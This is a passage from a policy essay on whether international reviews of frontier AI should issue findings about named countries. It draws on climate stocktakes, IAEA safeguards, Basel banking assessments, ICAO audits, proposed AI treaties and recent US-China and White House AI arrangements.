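Named criticism is common when an organisation can publish without anyone else's agreement, and less common in the last two rows, where governments have to agree with each other. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments wrote that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" but did not say who was building frontier AI. This fits the climate and nuclear talks, in which a named state could block the text.

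However, the evidence is thin, because there are only seven texts and they have different purposes. A declaration of principles might have left out companies even if one person had written it. Nobody has published successive drafts of these AI texts, which would show whether a name was removed or never included. The IPCC case is more convincing because the deleted figures survived in the longer report. The choice of subject also affects the result. The American government was interested in DeepSeek's failings, and a better test of official candour would be whether the same office published equally harsh findings about an American company.

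The two scientific reports show that scientists may describe a state's conduct without naming the state, even when no government can stop them from naming it. The evidence on the UN panel comes from a single report written in three months. The panel's planned brief on how well different forms of AI governance work will be a harder test, because the panel will have to say whose laws it examined or publish results that no government can apply to itself. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

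## Which kind of finding would suit an AI agreement among few host states?

The United States could publish its evaluation of DeepSeek without China's consent, and the UN panel could publish its report without either government's. An agreement to limit frontier AI would need both governments to sign. It would also need findings that gave each government a reason to comply, and those may not be the findings governments are most willing to sign.

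### The case for leaving names out

An AI agreement without the United States and China would cover little, because they train nearly all frontier models. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the remaining parties still produced most of the world's emissions. If the United States left an AI agreement, the agreement would lose most of the activity it covered.

The US and Chinese governments are both hard to bind. President Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI.) China has resisted outside verdicts on its climate policy since Copenhagen. Promising that no document will single them out removes one reason to refuse an agreement and one cause of quarrels at every later review.

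Both also have secrets to protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments often can't agree to limit weapons because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also show a rival where they are vulnerable. Findings about AI could do similar harm. If inspectors announced that one country had exceeded its compute limit in March, its rivals would learn how fast it was building. If they announced that a particular model had helped with biological weapons in a test, criminals would know which model to steal.

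Rivals could also use a finding that names a country as propaganda. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, praised an understanding with China on military AI. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official in his position could quote a sentence from an inspector's report to justify trade restrictions, and Chinese state media could present the same sentence as an insult.

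Governments that expect this treatment will report fewer of their own accidents. Pilots are similarly reluctant to report mistakes to the authority that licenses them. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before passing on the lessons.

Most of the UN's 193 members host no frontier AI, but their citizens use it and could be harmed by an accident. In the Paris stocktake, the Marshall Islands can discuss the global total on the same terms as China, and a collective review of AI could give Kenya or Chile similar standing. But that standing would come from membership, and non-hosts could equally belong to a body whose findings named individual host states, as they do in aviation.

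The secrecy argument is weaker if there are only two hosts, because each can subtract its own figure from a joint total.

### How conditional cooperation works

Some governments would limit their AI development only if their rivals did too, a pattern social scientists call conditional cooperation. This is the main argument for country-by-country findings, because such governments need to know which rivals kept their word.

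Suppose two hosts, X and Y, agree to limit the size of their training runs. Every year, each host either keeps to the limit or exceeds it. If both keep to it, they gain from shared safety, but a host that exceeds it alone gains a lead. The table gives invented values for one year.

| | Y keeps to the limit | Y exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| X keeps to the limit | X gets 3, Y gets 3 | X gets 0, Y gets 4 |
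| X exceeds it | X gets 4, Y gets 0 | X gets 1, Y gets 1 |

If the game lasts one year, X does better by exceeding the limit whatever Y does. X gets 4 instead of 3 if Y keeps to the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if Y exceeds it. The same is true for Y, so both exceed the limit and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both kept to it.

If the game continues, each host can promise to keep to the limit for as long as the other does, and to abandon it after discovering a breach. Suppose a host values a point next year at 80 per cent of a point now. One point every year for ever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or 5, so permanent restraint is worth 3 × 5, or 15. If X cheats and Y finds out within a year, X gets 4 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth only 4 + 0.8 × 5, or 8, so X keeps to the limit.

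The result changes if Y is slow to find out. If the breach goes unnoticed for five years, X collects 4 points in each of them before dropping to 1, which is worth about 15.1. Cheating now pays slightly better than restraint. In general, with these values, X keeps to the limit only if

dⁿ ≥ 1/3

where d is the value of a point next year relative to one now, and n is the number of years before Y notices. With d at 0.8, the left side is 0.41 after four years and just under a third after five. A review every five years, like the Paris stocktake, would come too late in this example.

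Findings on frontier AI might have to come much faster. If a single training run could give X a lead that Y could never close, Y could not take that gain away by threatening to abandon the limit later. Inspectors would then have to detect the run before X finished it.

Y also has to know whom to respond to. With two hosts, a collective verdict is enough, as the section on totals explained. Three or more hosts could still cooperate on the basis of a total, but their cooperation could break down when nobody had cheated. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) showed how this works for a cartel whose members can see the market price but not one another's output. When the price falls too far, they can't tell whether a member has cheated or demand is weak, so they all raise output for a while. The threat of this deters cheating, but it also leads to price wars when nobody has cheated. If AI hosts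 saw only a total, they would similarly have to abandon their limits together, and a counting error could be enough to trigger this. A finding that named Y would let X and Z respond to Y and keep their bargain with each other.

Many people cooperate more when others do, even if they have only collective information about the others. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give to a group for each possible average gift by the other members. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30 per cent gave nothing, whatever the others gave. But the students could respond only to the average, so a free rider who lowered it led the conditional givers to give less to the whole group.

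The closest precedent for an agreement between two rivals is New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010. They exchanged detailed data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year in the other's territory. The details stayed confidential, but the US State Department published a few totals for each country. In September 2022 it listed 1,420 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,549 for Russia, against a limit of 1,550. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Country-by-country findings did not protect the treaty from a wider conflict, but while it worked, each government could tell whether the other was over the limit.

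For conditional cooperation, the hosts only need to know who broke the limit. Publishing the country's name adds pressure from voters, investors and other governments. The drafters could therefore decide separately whether to judge each country and whether to publish the judgement.

### Promises without a shared target

The Paris parties had agreed on a temperature goal, so they could say that they were collectively off track. Governments have not agreed on a comparable goal for AI, such as how much risk to tolerate or how much computing power the world can safely use to train models. Reviewers therefore couldn't calculate how far the hosts' pledges fall short of a target, which is the most useful thing the Paris stocktake does. A collective-only review of AI would mostly consist of counts, such as how many hosts test models before release, and descriptions of risk, which the UN panel already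 provides.

Country-specific findings would mostly concern whether each host had kept its commitments. Reviewers could check whether a host had required tests before release, reported a serious accident, admitted inspectors or stayed under a limit. They could do this without an effort-sharing rule, but the parties would have to set a common minimum, as in the Montreal Protocol, so that no host gained by promising little.

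A minimum duty to test models before release is easier to share than a cap on total compute, because every host can adopt the same duty. A cap would have to be divided among countries, which would bring back the dispute from the climate talks. An equal cap would force the United States to give up far more than China, while a cap in proportion to current compute would make the American lead permanent.

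### Nuclear inspectors: confidential findings, public summary

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare what a government declares with their own measurements and other information. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency evaluates everything it knows about each state, deals with any anomalies, and reaches a conclusion about that state every year. It reports these conclusions to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. It publishes a statement and a summary but restricts the full report.

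The public figures are mostly counts of states, without names. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, and 182 of them had agreements covering all their nuclear material. Of these, 137 had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. According to IAEA figures, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 of the 137, and could conclude this only about declared material for 61. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency reached some conclusion for 175 states. The other 15 still had an old version of a protocol for states with very little nuclear material, under which inspectors learn too little to judge.

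The agency does publish some names. It named Morocco favorably, announcing that the country had received the broader conclusion for the first time. The public part of its report for 2024 also discussed Iran at length, according to *IAEA's Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (2025), a post on the blog Soldier of the Pen.

A serious case leads to a separate report on the country. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general sent both the board and the UN Security Council a report on Iran marked for official use only (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The board can make such reports public, as it did with an earlier one on Iran at its meeting of 20 November 2025.

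Unlike the Paris parties, the board can decide by vote, so the accused country has no veto. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and Iran accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. Israel must have planned the attack long before the vote, so the finding probably didn't cause it, but the episode shows how dangerous a named finding can be for the country concerned. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). Iran then restricted cooperation, so the agency knew less about its programme than before.

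Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that governments share more intelligence with an international body that can keep it secret. An AI inspectorate would need such intelligence, and companies would want similar protection for their trade secrets.

The IAEA has had little practice in judging the strongest states. The eight states without agreements covering all their nuclear material are the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which opened selected civil sites voluntarily, and India, Israel and Pakistan. Inspectors don't assess the American or Chinese arsenals. In an AI agreement, the two most powerful members would be the main subjects of inspection, so the IAEA's record with weaker states may be a poor guide to how those two would react.

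### Published grades for banking rules

The United States and China have both accepted published grades from other countries on their bank capital rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members come from 28 jurisdictions, sets non-binding standards for how much capital banks should hold. Since 2012 the committee has run a programme in which experts from other members assess whether a jurisdiction's rules match the standards.

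The assessors compare the local rules with the Basel text, visit the regulators and estimate how much any deviation matters for large international banks. They grade each part and the whole as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The committee publishes the report with a response from the assessed authority. Regulators can correct their rules before a cut-off date, and the assessors grade the corrected version. China's regulator did this during its 2013 assessment and was graded compliant.

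In December 2014 the assessors graded the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant. One reason for the EU's grade was an exemption that let banks hold less capital against some derivatives trades with companies, pension funds and governments. The EU kept the exemption and stayed on the committee. The grades therefore helped regulators who were willing to correct their rules, but had little effect on a large member that had decided to keep its own. Both the United States and the EU missed the January 2023 deadline members had set for adopting the final part of the standards.

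The grades also cover less than the public might think, because the assessors judge rules rather than banks. They found Swiss capital rules compliant in 2013, ten years before Credit Suisse collapsed. Assessors under an AI agreement could grade whether a host state's testing law matched the agreed text, but a good grade wouldn't prove that the models built by that state's companies were safe.

Basel's members could accept published grades partly because banking rules are already public, so a grade reveals no secrets. They also had a detailed common text to compare the rules with. AI host states' laws are public too, but these states have no common text to compare them with.

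### How aviation audits became public

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for airlines and the authorities that supervise them. In 1992, before ICAO had audited any country, the US aviation regulator began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. It started publishing the results in 1994. Foreign governments disliked having one country judge the others, which gave them a reason to prefer a common system.

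ICAO began with voluntary, confidential assessments in 1996 and made audits compulsory for all members from 1999. Governments at first saw only summaries of one another's results. At a conference in March 2006, the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to let ICAO publish the results. Publication required each government's consent, but ICAO would list on its website any government that had not consented by March 2008.

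Auditors ask each government hundreds of standard questions, such as whether it has enough qualified inspectors, and ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers. If auditors find that a government is letting airlines operate without meeting minimum requirements, they raise a "significant safety concern". The government gets a short time to correct it before ICAO tells everyone else.

Thailand shows how a public finding about one country can work. After an audit in early 2015 found serious problems in licensing, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding routes. ICAO made its concern public that June. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The pressure came mainly from other countries' control over their airspace and airports. The FATF's grey list similarly gets its force from banks.

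ICAO also audits how well countries protect airports against attack, but it doesn't publish the detailed results, because terrorists could use them. An AI body could similarly publish whether a host had a working system of tests and inspectors, but withhold the weaknesses that the tests had found.

### Four designs compared

An AI review could use one of four designs based on the models. The judgements in the table are estimates, since nobody has tried any of these designs on frontier AI.

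| Design | Participation | Pressure | Secrecy | Usefulness to non-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective-only findings | Easiest for hosts to accept | Little pressure on any one host | Hides details, but a total exposes figures when hosts are few | Describes the overall risk, not which government to press |
| Named facts without scores | Acceptable to many if the facts are simple | Moderate, if partners or voters care | Safe for laws and procedures, risky for compute | High, because readers can check each host |
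| Confidential country findings with a public collective summary | Acceptable if hosts trust the inspectors | Strong between hosts, weak in public | Best for sensitive details, if nobody leaks | Low, unless non-hosts sit on the governing board |
| Published grades among hosts | Hardest | Potentially strongest | Safe for rules, risky for conduct or capability | High, but readers may mistake a grade for proof of safety |

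Collective-only findings are best for participation, so they would suit a broad forum on AI risk better than an agreement in which each host state's restraint depended on the others'.

Findings that state facts about a named country without scoring it have the modest advantage of leaving its government little to dispute. Reviewers could report that a host had no law requiring tests before release, or that it had not answered an inquiry. The Paris compliance committee named three countries on this kind of evidence. But a host could satisfy reviewers on paper by passing a weak law or hiring an inspector with no budget, and its entry would look the same as one for a serious effort.

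Confidential country findings fit conditional cooperation best, because the hosts learn what they need and the public doesn't see the details. However, a host that broke its promise would answer only to other governments, which might drop the matter in exchange for a tariff concession. Non-hosts would also have to trust a summary they couldn't check. Giving them seats on the governing board, as at the IAEA, would help, but more people could then leak the findings.

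Published grades would be the kind of finding most likely to deter or offend a host. They also need a detailed standard and assessors whom both the United States and China accept. With so few hosts, each new grade would look like a score in the rivalry between the two countries, whatever it measured.

The designs can be combined. Reviewers could publish facts about each country's laws and procedures while sharing findings on compute, dangerous capabilities and accidents only with the host states. They would need a rule, adopted in advance, for when a confidential finding becomes public. ICAO sets governments a deadline, while the IAEA leaves the decision to a vote of its board. A deadline would be safer in an agreement with two dominant members, because each could lobby its allies before a vote.

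### What treaty proposals imply about names

Researchers have proposed very different AI treaties, and the loosest resemble the climate treaties. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, under which governments would agree on broad aims first and add more specific protocols later. Governments could then postpone deciding whether findings should name individual countries, as they did in the 1992 climate convention. If the protocols used self-chosen pledges, the drafters would face the same decision as the Paris parties, but without a temperature goal to measure the combined pledges against.

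Companies already tried something similar at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds they would set themselves. Outside groups have compared the frameworks by name, but governments created no official body to do so.

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a certification system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international AI organisation would set standards and certify countries, not individual companies, for supervising AI properly. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to them. Trager and colleagues drew on ICAO and the FATF, among other models.

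Certification has to name countries, because other governments need to know whose goods to refuse. But it reveals little else, since a country is either certified or not. The import ban, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, would make leaving the agreement costly. It would be weakest against the two largest hosts, the United States and China. Many countries could refuse AI products from a small uncertified state, but few could refuse American ones, and most would hesitate to give up Chinese manufactured goods. The threat would work on either country only if the other had joined with most of its trading partners. The proposal also covers only civilian AI.

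Restrictive proposals depend most on country-specific findings. Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. Verification is central because the members would not trust one another. A collective finding would be of little use to them, since a single state that broke the cap could create the danger the treaty exists to prevent.

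Inspectors might be able to reach such findings without exposing much confidential information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. The methods aim to confirm compliance while keeping models and data confidential. If this worked, a host could learn that its rival had kept to the limit without learning how much compute the rival had. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools. For now, a treaty that relied on precise findings would depend partly on human inspectors and intelligence services.

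### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on any limit that a stocktake could review. In September 2026, their officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

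The two governments described the dialogue in almost the same words but gave it different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said its purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on television, and neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according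 to VOA. The governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had said he was reluctant to add any. He gave no details of what they would cover or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

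The incident channel is already country-specific, because a government that sends an alert identifies itself. It is also confidential, so it is closest to the third design in the table, but it has no inspectors. Neither China nor the United States can tell whether the other has had no serious incident or has decided not to report one. The channel could help in an emergency, but it can't yet support conditional cooperation.

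The exchange on testing could matter more in the long run. Basel's assessors and ICAO's auditors had a set of agreed standards before they judged anyone. If American and Chinese officials settled on even a short list of tests that every frontier model should pass before release, each government could report which of its country's models had taken them. Inspectors could later check those reports in private.

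Compute would be a bad place to start, because China has a strong reason to withhold an accurate figure for Chinese compute. American officials would use that figure to judge whether their export rule of 16 November was working, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over that rule.

The United States may also come to host even more of the world's compute. Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad and has announced penalties for those that try. If he carries this out, it will be even easier to infer the American figure from a published total.

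The understanding on military decisions is harder to review under any of the four designs. The two governments would first have to define what counts as a major military action and as human involvement. Even then, neither would let inspectors watch its commanders at work, so each would have to rely on the other's statements and its own spies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six American companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company sets up technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest, and that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

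This system's findings will concern companies and will be hard to compare. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Each auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's board. Because the company chooses its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as the World Bank's staff had with governments whose money the Bank needed.

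Audits that American companies commission and their own directors receive are a poor basis for conditional cooperation, because China has no reason to trust the results. Under the certification proposal, reviewers would ask whether the United States supervises its companies adequately, and a voluntary accord with no legal force would probably not satisfy them. An American government could raise a similar objection to China, whose regulators answer to the ruling party and publish little about how they test individual models.

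The accord offers a small, early test of reporting facts about named parties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the signatories set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

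Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, and the check requires no grade or judgement about safety. The White House could report that all six companies had met the deadline, that five had, or which one had not. A company named for missing a deadline it had chosen could hardly dispute the standard, and its customers and investors would know to question it.
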